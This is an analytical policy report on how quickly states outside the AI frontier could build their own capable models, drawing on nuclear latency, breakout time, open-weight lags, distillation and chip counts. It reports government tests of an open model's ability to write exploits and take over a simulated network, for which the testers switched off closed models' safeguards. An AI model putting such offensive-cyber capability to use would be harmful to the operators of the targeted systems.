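# Latent AI capability: how fast states outside the frontier could catch up in a crash program

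## Nuclear latency and what it means for AI

Latent AI capability is the ability of a state without a frontier AI developer to produce a model of a stated level within a stated time, once its government decides to. The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. In late 2026, a few US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build those models, and Chinese developers follow close behind. Most other states rent access to American models or download models that developers give away. The government of such a state may want its own strong model quickly because a supplier has cut it off or a rival has broken an agreement to slow AI down. It would then start a crash program, a state-directed effort that puts speed above cost and uses emergency powers.

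This report is about how long a crash program to catch up in AI would take. Nuclear strategy analysts have studied a similar question since the 1960s, namely how quickly states that could build a bomb, but have not, might build one.

### Latency and hedging

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. To compare countries, researchers mostly count the plants that can produce the material for a bomb's core, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both also serve civilian power. The article *Atomic Ambiguity* accordingly defines latency as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

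*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset on this capacity covering 1939 to 2012. The public plant-level version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253 entries, with notes on whether each plant served military purposes, had foreign assistance or was possibly secret. By this measure, 31 states have been latent at some point. *Atomic Ambiguity* lists 13 states that have ever had nuclear weapons, so at least 18 of the 31 never acquired them. However, the measure only classifies states as latent or not latent, and doesn't estimate how long a latent state would need to build a weapon.

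Latency is a capacity, and hedging is the policy of keeping the option of a forbidden or costly capability open without exercising it. The political scientist Ariel Levite popularized the term "hedging". In *Never Say Never Again*, he asked why the dozens of nuclear powers that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. He mainly credited the United States, which created a political climate that rewarded restraint, and he warned that some of the restrained states might change course. Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) sorts hedgers by what holds them back. A technical hedger has the civilian industry but no plan to use it for weapons. An insurance hedger shortens its path to a bomb in case its protector leaves or its neighbors grow more dangerous. A hard hedger has much of a weapons program in place and is waiting for a political decision. Narang counts Japan among the insurance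 hedgers.

### Japan's nuclear option

Japan has the largest civilian plutonium program of any state that has renounced nuclear weapons by treaty. At the end of 2025, it owned about 44.4 tons of plutonium separated from spent fuel (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026).

Most of that plutonium is abroad, out of Japan's reach. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) gives 8.6 tons in Japan and 35.8 tons abroad at the end of 2024. *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025), from CNIC, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, puts about 21.7 tons of the foreign share in the United Kingdom and 14.1 tons in France. Both countries reprocessed Japanese fuel, and the plutonium is in principle to be returned as reactor fuel, as the industry body JAIF explains. A newer split, 9.9 tons at home and 34.5 abroad at the end of 2025, matches the official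 total of 44.4 tons but is available only second-hand, from a Chinese arms-control official cited in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Since Japan recovered no new plutonium in 2025, any increase at home must have come from Europe.

Even the 8.6 tons of plutonium held in Japan is enough for about a thousand bombs, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for one. If material were the only obstacle, Japan would be days or weeks from a weapon.

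Estimates of how long Japan would need to build nuclear weapons range from six months or less to at least a decade, according to *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013). A secret 2006 study for the Japanese government estimated that it would take at least three to five years before trial production of a miniaturized warhead could start. Much of the disagreement arises because some analysts were estimating the time to build a single device, while others meant an arsenal that could survive a first strike, with submarines to carry it and a command system to control it. Samuels and Schoff also think a Japanese program would more likely use enriched uranium from the plant at Rokkasho than plutonium from power reactors, which makes weapon design harder. They list warhead design, reliable delivery vehicles and a place to test among the things Japan lacks. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard,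 2026) adds detonation technology and metallurgy.

Scholars disagree about whether Japan hedges on purpose. Samuels and Schoff quote a 1969 foreign ministry study that called for keeping the economic and technical potential for nuclear weapons whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also quote a 1971 memo by the defense official Takuya Kubo, who thought that a visible capacity to build such weapons would worry Washington into keeping its promise to defend Japan. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the defense minister, Satoshi Morimoto, defended nuclear power as the basis of a "latent deterrent". The French military research institute IRSEM says Tokyo uses latency as leverage over China, North Korea and the United States. Albessard is more skeptical, arguing that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy at the top and that none of the known government studies recommended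 a bomb. The record seems to show that some officials valued the option of building a bomb, but not that they followed a coordinated strategy. Their intent hardly matters for estimating lead time, because the plants exist either way.

Albessard raises an objection that bears more directly on crash programs. Building a bomb would take time, rivals would notice the work, and Japan would be less safe until it finished than before it started. Current politics have not removed that problem. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that Japan's three non-nuclear principles (not to possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons) would stay unchanged. A year later her party said it would revise the country's security documents by the end of 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*. The principle most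 likely to give way is the one against admitting weapons, which concerns American bombs rather than Japanese ones.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the decision to build until the capability exists. Nuclear analysts usually measure only the time until the state has enough material for one bomb, because they can calculate that part. The best-known use of this measure is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from that point. Before the deal, US officials estimated that Iran was two to three months away.

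The calculation is a division: the enrichment work that one bomb needs, over the work that the permitted centrifuges do in a year. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For a product P, waste W and feed F, all in kilograms, the work is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)),

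where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU, and a bomb's worth takes about 5,400 SWU.

The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Each does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so together they do about 4,550. At that rate, the required enrichment would take 14 months.

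Two of the inputs behind the 14-month estimate are uncertain. If an IR-1 produces only 0.8 SWU a year, the time rises to 16 months. If Iran left 0.4 percent in the waste, it would use more feed but finish in a little over 12 months. The deal also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. Nearly two thirds of the work of reaching 90 percent lies below that level, so feeding in this stock first cuts the 14 months to just under 12. "About a year" is therefore a sound estimate, provided that Iran hid no machines and put none of its dismantled ones back into service. The United States left the deal in 2018, but some advocates of an AI pause now want to borrow its design.

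### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

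Developers produce a model's weights in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialized chips. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts the next fragment of text, called a token, over trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. In post-training, engineers train the model further on worked examples and on tasks whose results a program or a person can grade. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that can write software or carry out long assignments. Developers can give a model some of the same skills more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model.

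Compute is the computing work that all this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, well below the frontier of late 2026, would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 reaches in practice, 10,000 chips would finish the training run in 17 days. This is the same calculation as the one for Iran, with chips in place of centrifuges and FLOP in place of SWU, and it leaves out just as much. Developers use a great deal of compute on experiments and failed runs before the final one.

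Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, about two operations per weight for each token. The example model fits on a single server with eight chips, and a government that downloads such a model can have it working the same day. Serving millions of users, like training, takes large data centers. A crash program has to supply the ability to train the next model, which having a finished one does not by itself provide.

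### The "AI latency" proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, carried the concept over to AI in May 2026, on the legal and security site Lawfare. They see European policy stuck between two bad options. Full independence from American technology would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade. Pure adoption, in which Europe uses foreign models and stops worrying about who makes them, leaves nothing to fall back on if access ends. Their middle course is the capacity to build a substitute quickly in a crisis. It would begin with a coalition of willing countries, each with a national laboratory, company or agency that knows how to build and adapt open models, and it has five elements:

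1. A flagship program, in a permanent institution, to distill and repeatedly adapt the leading open-weight models. The model here is Singapore's SEA-LION, which a state-backed team built on Meta's and Alibaba's open weights.
2. Shared computing centers and strategic datasets, so that serious pretraining can happen on home soil.
3. People with experience of every stage, from data engineering to deployment and safety.
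4. Governments that buy open-source systems and practice switching between suppliers.
5. An agreement on when to activate the rest.

The fifth element is the trigger. Ward-Jackson and McBride want something like NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions and a loss of access that hits critical sectors. They expect that without a prior agreement, governments would argue while the services fail. The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to US models came a month after their proposal.

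The proposal aims at a "good enough" model below the frontier, which is far more attainable than racing OpenAI. But the article doesn't define "good enough", set a deadline, or specify how much compute to hold in reserve, so nobody can yet say whether a given country has AI latency in this sense. Some of the institutions it proposes to build on also look weak. For Germany, it suggests the Sovereign Tech Agency, whose strength by its own account is maintaining software, and that is poor preparation for a large training run. The article treats Japan as the clearest precedent, a country with the depth for rapid weaponization. Estimates of how long Japan would need range from six months to a decade, which suggests more caution. Its stock of nuclear material is large and well documented, but analysts disagree about almost every step that would have to follow.

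### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Much of a weapons program does have a counterpart in a crash program for AI.

| Nuclear weapons program | Crash program for AI |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges and reprocessing plants | AI chips in data centers with enough electricity |
| Enrichment work (SWU) | Compute (FLOP) |
| A stock of low-enriched uranium | An open-weight model that engineers can train further |
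| Warhead design and metallurgy | Unpublished know-how about training and post-training |
| Missiles, submarines, command systems | Chips and services for running the model at scale |
| Safeguards and inspectors | No established counterpart |

The third row matters most. Low-enriched uranium looks harmless, but producing it takes most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Similarly, an open-weight model may already contain most of the work needed to build a frontier model. The actual share has to be measured, and it changes with every release.

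Breakout time means something different for AI because the frontier keeps moving. A bomb of 1945 design can still destroy a city, so a state that needs ten years to build one has a weapon at the end. A state that needs two years to match today's best AI model ends up two years behind the frontier. Breakout time for AI therefore means little unless the capability level is specified. A country 12 months behind the frontier whose crash program advances one and a half times as fast as the leaders would reach today's frontier in 8 months but catch the leaders only after 24. If it only matched their pace, it would reach today's level in a year but never catch them.

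Plutonium also lasts much longer than AI chips. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) estimated in March that Japan had recently lost about 0.05 of its 44.5 tons to radioactive decay. Chips wear out, and well before that they fall behind newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. A country that stockpiled chips in 2026 and then stopped buying would have a poor hedge by 2032. Japan, Germany and the Gulf monarchies also depend on imports because none of them makes advanced AI chips in volume, whereas Japan can enrich uranium at its own plant in Rokkasho. The closer nuclear parallel is the four fifths of Japan's plutonium held in Britain and France. Japan owns it but could not count on it in a crash program, just as a government could not count on computing capacity it rents in another country.

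Despite these handicaps, AI capacity has the advantage of earning money. Warheads do not, and Samuels and Schoff judged in 2013 that even Japan's civilian plutonium program was working neither economically nor technically. Ward-Jackson and McBride emphasize this difference, since the engineers who adapt models and the data centers that run them are useful every day. Commercial use makes hedging cheap, perhaps cheaper than they allow for, because private firms may pay for much of it. It also makes hedging hard to recognize. A reprocessing plant raises suspicion, but a data center looks the same whether its owner sells cloud services or is waiting for a government order to begin a crash program. When that order comes, though, the chips will be in use, and someone will have to take them away from paying customers.

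Finally, model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied and carried out of a country on a few hard drives. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every state with the chips to train it further starts from a better position, and the release cannot be undone. Stealing weights gives the thief the same advantage. States can therefore gain AI latency without any effort of their own. This makes it less useful as bargaining leverage, because a capacity that many countries share does not impress US officials. Unlike bombs, AI models also speed up the development of their successors, by writing code and running experiments.

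The nuclear and AI cases also differ in motive. Japan has no bomb because its governments have repeatedly decided against building one, under a treaty that forbids it and with an ally's protection. No treaty forbids Germany or Japan from training a frontier model, and they lack one mainly because the attempt is expensive and they started late. In Levite's and Narang's terms, most states outside the frontier are hardly hedging. The political decision to build, which matters so much in the nuclear literature, would still leave them with nearly all of the practical work to do.

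## The distance to the frontier and how fast it changes

How much work a crash program faces depends on what the government wants it to achieve. One goal is a usable fallback, a model good enough to keep ministries, hospitals and software firms working after a foreign supplier cuts them off. Another is to reach the starting frontier, the level of the best models on the day the program begins. A third is parity, a model as good as the leaders' best on the day the program finishes.

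### What a state can download

A state outside the frontier starts with the best open-weight models, and in 2026 most of the strongest have been Chinese. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July. Moonshot later released those weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. American companies have also returned to open-weight models. Meta launched Muse Spark Open in October, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model to date, as News' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports.

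The newest releases come close to the frontier on published scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. So in December anyone could download a model that matched the best scores of early September.

Even a model as large as Kimi K3 runs on little hardware. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so three servers would hold the model. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers. A government could therefore have a basic fallback in days, though it would still have to test the model and adapt it to local languages and software.

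### Measuring the lag

The most cited estimate of the lag comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 159. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

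Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months from 2023 to late 2025, but that average depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

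Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, which never enter the index.

The first of these warnings has good support. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team behind the WeirdML coding test, recorded when a closed model first passed each score threshold and when an open model followed. Open models lagged by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. But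 the team suspects that the gap on real work is larger still, because leading closed developers have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

Government testers' estimates fall in between. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and like one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

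It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so that gap has since narrowed. The WeirdML team found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a lag of 4.4 months to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The fit also has the task length that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems a better reason to distrust the fit than to expect open models to take the lead.

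For a crash program, six months looks like a fair working figure, with four as the optimistic figure and ten as the pessimistic one. These estimates all measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match, so they don't show how long open developers will need to match today's closed models. AISI makes this caveat about two April 2026 releases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

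A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still score well below it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another composite index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. By then the leading closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest example of a capability gap that is hidden when the distance is measured in months. The two institutes tested the model in July, before Moonshot released the weights. On ExploitBench, it had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks, with credit for each stage completed. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide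 margin* reports that the leading US models averaged about 76 percent.

The last stage was to gain the ability to run any code on the target machine, which is what an attacker most wants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The institutes also used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

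The comparison is imperfect because the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also very uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Still, zero against 20 is hard to attribute to noise. The four-month lag holds for a government that wants a model to draft letters, but a government that wants one to find flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does starts much further behind.

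### Distillation and what would end it

Distillation probably explains part of why open models stay so close to the frontier. The developer of the weaker model writes or collects a large set of tasks and sends them to the stronger model. It discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. If it has the stronger model's weights, it can also train on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Customers of a closed model mostly receive only the text.

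Training a model on worked solutions takes little money or compute. A million solutions of 10,000 tokens each make 10 billion tokens, which cost $250,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Training a model with 100 billion weights on them takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of what it takes to pretrain the same model on 10 trillion tokens.

With distillation, the follower can copy only what the stronger model shows. The Decoder says distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That would fit the test, because the public versions of the US models have safeguards against requests for exploits, so Kimi K3 would have had few good answers to learn from.

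Closed developers can make distillation harder without leaving the market. They can show a model's final answer but not its reasoning, forbid distillation in their contracts, and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries. None of these measures is fully effective, since a million queries spread over many accounts look much like ordinary business use. Withdrawing the best models from general sale would end distillation from the frontier. Leicht (2026) adds in *The Moonshot* that followers, who can now use a leading model and watch its performance to guess how its makers built it, would lose that source of information too.

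Access to frontier models can be withdrawn quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A follower that lost access this way would keep the answers it had already collected and every open model it had already downloaded, but these would become increasingly outdated.

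### The gap in numbers

The Epoch index can be used to estimate how far a cutoff would set back a crash program. The frontier rose by 12 points on the index between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro a year later. The rate is almost 15 points a year if measured from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A reasonable figure for calculations is 14 points a year.

At that pace, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. But the average gap Epoch measured was 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11, and the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8. The results differ because the four months come from the lenient test, which counts an open model as caught up even if it scores a few points lower. A program should plan for a starting gap of 5 to 8 points.

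That gap is small compared with the further 35 points the frontier moves during a 30-month program. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro was 33 points and took just over three years. The table shows positions after 30 months, with the starting frontier set at zero.

| What happens during the program | Frontier | Best open model | Points left to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open releases keep pace | +35 | +27 to +30 | 5 to 8 |
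| Open releases continue but gain only 10 points a year | +35 | +17 to +20 | 15 to 18 |
| Open releases stop on day one | +35 | −8 to −5 | 40 to 43 |
| An agreement freezes the frontier, open releases continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agreement freezes the frontier, open releases stop | 0 | −8 to −5 | 5 to 8 |

If open releases keep pace, the state passes the frontier as it stood at the start of the program after four to seven months, by downloading the next open model. Its own training then matters only for the last 5 to 8 points.

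If releases stop, the program has to produce all further progress itself. Call the starting gap *g*, the leaders' pace *r* and the program's pace *s*, both in points a year. After *T* years the gap is

g + (r − s) · T.

A program that starts 8 points behind the leaders and advances half as fast will be 25.5 points, or 22 months, behind them after 30 months. To reach parity by then, it would have to gain 17 points a year from the first day, which no program can do because obtaining chips and people takes time. Suppose instead that it makes no progress for a year and then matches the leaders' pace. It reaches the leaders' starting level in month 19. By month 30, it is 13 points above that level but 22 points behind the leaders. To reach parity by month 30, it would have to advance twice as fast as the leaders after the first year.

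An agreement that freezes the frontier removes this problem, because reaching parity then only requires reaching the starting frontier. The last row of the table is then the worst case, and open-weight developers have repeatedly covered a distance of 5 to 8 points in about half a year.

Which row applies depends largely on decisions in Washington and at a handful of companies. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are both more capable as a hedge and more politically exposed than most people assume. The second row gets too little attention. Chinese and American firms might keep publishing weights for years but fall further behind the closed frontier because they can no longer distill it, and a government that tracked only whether releases continued would miss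 the change.

The calculation assumes a steady pace. If AI models speed up AI research, the frontier will move faster than 14 points a year, at least for developers that have the best models. Some points also take more effort to gain than others. The first few may require only more training with published methods, but the last few before parity require methods that only the leaders know.

### Algorithmic efficiency

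Reaching a given level of performance also takes less compute every year, thanks to better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods. These gains are called algorithmic efficiency. Epoch's table gives compute estimates for some models, so comparing pairs with similar scores shows roughly how fast the compute requirement falls.

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points higher with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. This means the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Comparing two much weaker models, Meta's Llama 2-70B (July 2023) and a small Alibaba coding model (September 2024), gives a factor of 2.7 a year.

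More recent pairs suggest far higher rates. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. At 2.8 times a year, that reduction should have taken more than two years, but it took less than six months. Better algorithms can hardly explain all of it. Distillation would reduce the compute a follower needs without any advance in method, and tuning to public benchmarks would raise its score without a matching gain in ability. Epoch also labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. About threefold a year is the more cautious basis for planning, though a program that can still distill may do considerably better.

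Even at the cautious rate, the starting frontier comes within reach. Using GPT-5's estimated compute would take 191 days on 10,000 H100 chips. Reaching the same level on those chips would take 68 days a year later and 24 days after two years. A state that starts training later therefore needs less computing time, which offsets some of the delay in a slow program.

Parity doesn't get easier in the same way, because the leaders use the better methods too, on more chips. Suppose that a leader has *k* times the follower's compute, that both increase theirs by a factor *b* each year, and that better algorithms stretch everyone's compute by a factor *a*. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

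ln k / ln (a · b) years.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so 3 is a plausible value for *b*. With a tenth of the leader's compute and *a* at 2.8, the follower is 13 months behind. If faster algorithmic progress doubled *a*, the lag would shrink to 10 months, but the leader would still have ten times as much compute. These estimates assume that the follower learns of each new method immediately, but leading developers have stopped publishing many of theirs.

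DeepSeek's models show how much a follower can improve without more chips. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the company raised its score from 133 to 146, almost as much as the frontier rises in a year, while increasing training compute by only about a quarter. Much of the gain came from post-training, in which the model learned to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek made this gain in a year when every leading American model was commercially available.

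### Which target is worth reaching

Modest targets are technically easier to reach, but Leicht argues that they would not serve their purpose. Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote just after the June cutoff. He argues against fast following, in which a developer stays a roughly constant number of months behind the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models and those models decide economic and military contests, a follower cannot see the models it is trying to match, and second place offers no protection. If access stays open, a country can buy the best models and save the expense of building worse ones.

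He adds that the gap would keep widening, because a company that does its research with much better models than it sells will pull ahead of everyone who has to buy. He therefore concludes that middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have some influence, should either pay for a full attempt at the frontier or not build at all. He expects a well-funded coalition to have its first model within months of opening its first data centers. That model would be a few months behind the frontier, and the coalition might have a frontier model two years after launch.

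The two-year estimate looks optimistic. With a starting gap of 8 points, the coalition would have to gain 36 points to reach parity in two years, or 18 a year, which is almost a third faster than the leaders. If it lost the first six months to preparation, it would need 24 a year. Leicht makes the estimate conditional on things going well, and he half expects readers to take the whole plan as proof that it cannot be done.

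In their "AI latency" proposal, Ward-Jackson and McBride instead assume that the frontier is out of Europe's reach, and want only a "good enough" model that keeps essential services running in a crisis. For that purpose, the model's age matters less than whether it works and whether anyone abroad can switch it off. Such a model may also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and the comparable closed model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, cost about $15.

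Leicht's dilemma leaves out cutoffs like the June restrictions, which were sudden and severe and which the US government later lifted. A fallback is most valuable in a cutoff of that kind, which lasts long enough to do damage but ends before any crash program could deliver. Governments also have to decide on a fallback before they know whether access will stay open, so it can be worth having even if they never need it. Leicht does grant that followers weaken American leverage somewhat and give secure access where the frontier doesn't matter, and he would encourage them as ordinary economic policy.

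Leicht's argument is stronger when a country faces an opponent with better models. A tax office can work with last year's model, but Kimi K3's results suggest that a cyber defense agency can't if its attackers have this year's. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says the line between uses that need frontier AI and uses that can do with "good enough" AI is critical and often unresolved. Much of the disagreement between Leicht and the latency camp is about where to draw that line. A government could sensibly prepare a fallback for most of its services and still need something better for a few.

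*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four future scenarios based on the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", meaning the performance gap that separates top models from cheaper ones, including those with open weights. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Scale brings dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation, and Washington restricts the best systems. Tiered Access also has a large gap, but progress is slower. The gap is small in the other two scenarios, with fast progress in Transform or Die and slow progress in Adopt for Advantage.

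Leicht's argument holds in Chokepoint World, where a downloaded model loses its value quickly and only parity would restore a country's independence. Parity is also hardest to reach there, because that world corresponds to the rows of the table in which open releases stop or fall behind. Where the premium is small, a fallback comes close to the frontier anyway, and a government gains more from using models than from training them.

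The Carnegie team warns that the world may move from one scenario to another and advises governments to seek leverage over the AI supply chain, which is useful in almost every scenario. The evidence from 2026 fits a moderate premium in general use and a large one in hacking. A state that prepares only a fallback is relying on the premium staying moderate. A state that wants more than a fallback needs the means to train its own models, starting with AI chips.

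## Obtaining AI chips

One equation gives the number of chips that a training run needs:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it can perform under ideal conditions, and its utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Utilization stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because a large run has to restart when hardware fails.

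Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers (about a tenth less for the version in ordinary eight-chip servers). At 35 percent utilization, one chip performs 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 73,500 chips, or 75,000 with some spares. The table gives the numbers for 90-day runs of three sizes.

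| Training compute | Blackwell-class chips | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-5, estimated) | 9,700 | 21,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 73,500 | 161,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 735,000 | 1.6 million |

Skilled engineers can lower these chip counts. Blackwell chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a team that can keep training stable at that precision needs about half as many. A less experienced team might reach only 25 percent utilization and would then need 103,000 chips for the middle row.

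A program can also use fewer chips if it trains for longer. With 25,000 Blackwell chips, the middle run would take 265 days. But at the cautious rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for the same result would halve in that time, and the frontier would rise by about 10 points on Epoch's index. Runs much longer than half a year therefore make little sense for a program trying to catch up.

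### Why one run's worth is too little

A program with exactly 75,000 chips would have to get everything right the first time. Developers normally test data mixtures and model designs on many smaller models before a large run. Leicht adds that post-training has become much more expensive since 2025, and that a developer needs computing power to run its own AI agents. For these reasons he calls the widely quoted costs of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 misleading, even if the final run cost only a few million dollars.

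His own estimate is that a coalition aiming for parity would need at least 3 million Blackwell-class chips over four years. This assumes that the coalition needs about as much computing as one major American developer has scheduled, with less of it for customers and more for research. He says he is no expert on chips and could be off by a lot, but he trusts the order of magnitude.

The equation suggests that the estimate is reasonable. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use a quarter of 3 million chips for 90 days, leaving the rest for experiments, post-training and agents. With the same proportions, a program aiming for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 300,000 chips. The US government has considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. At 500,000 a year, a state would have 300,000 chips after seven months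 and 3 million after six years.

### Logic wafers

Chip production starts with logic wafers. A factory, or fab, processes these silicon discs and cuts them into dies, which do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. It runs several generations of its manufacturing process at once and names them in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

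*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as having replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new computing capacity. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and around 100 percent by the end of that year, and TSMC delayed maintenance to increase output. Customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and they had fully booked a fourth fab in Arizona before its construction began.

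TSMC can't respond quickly because a new fab takes two to four years to build. It had also been deliberately cautious, because chipmakers had expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be partly duplicates, and some took heavy losses. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off.

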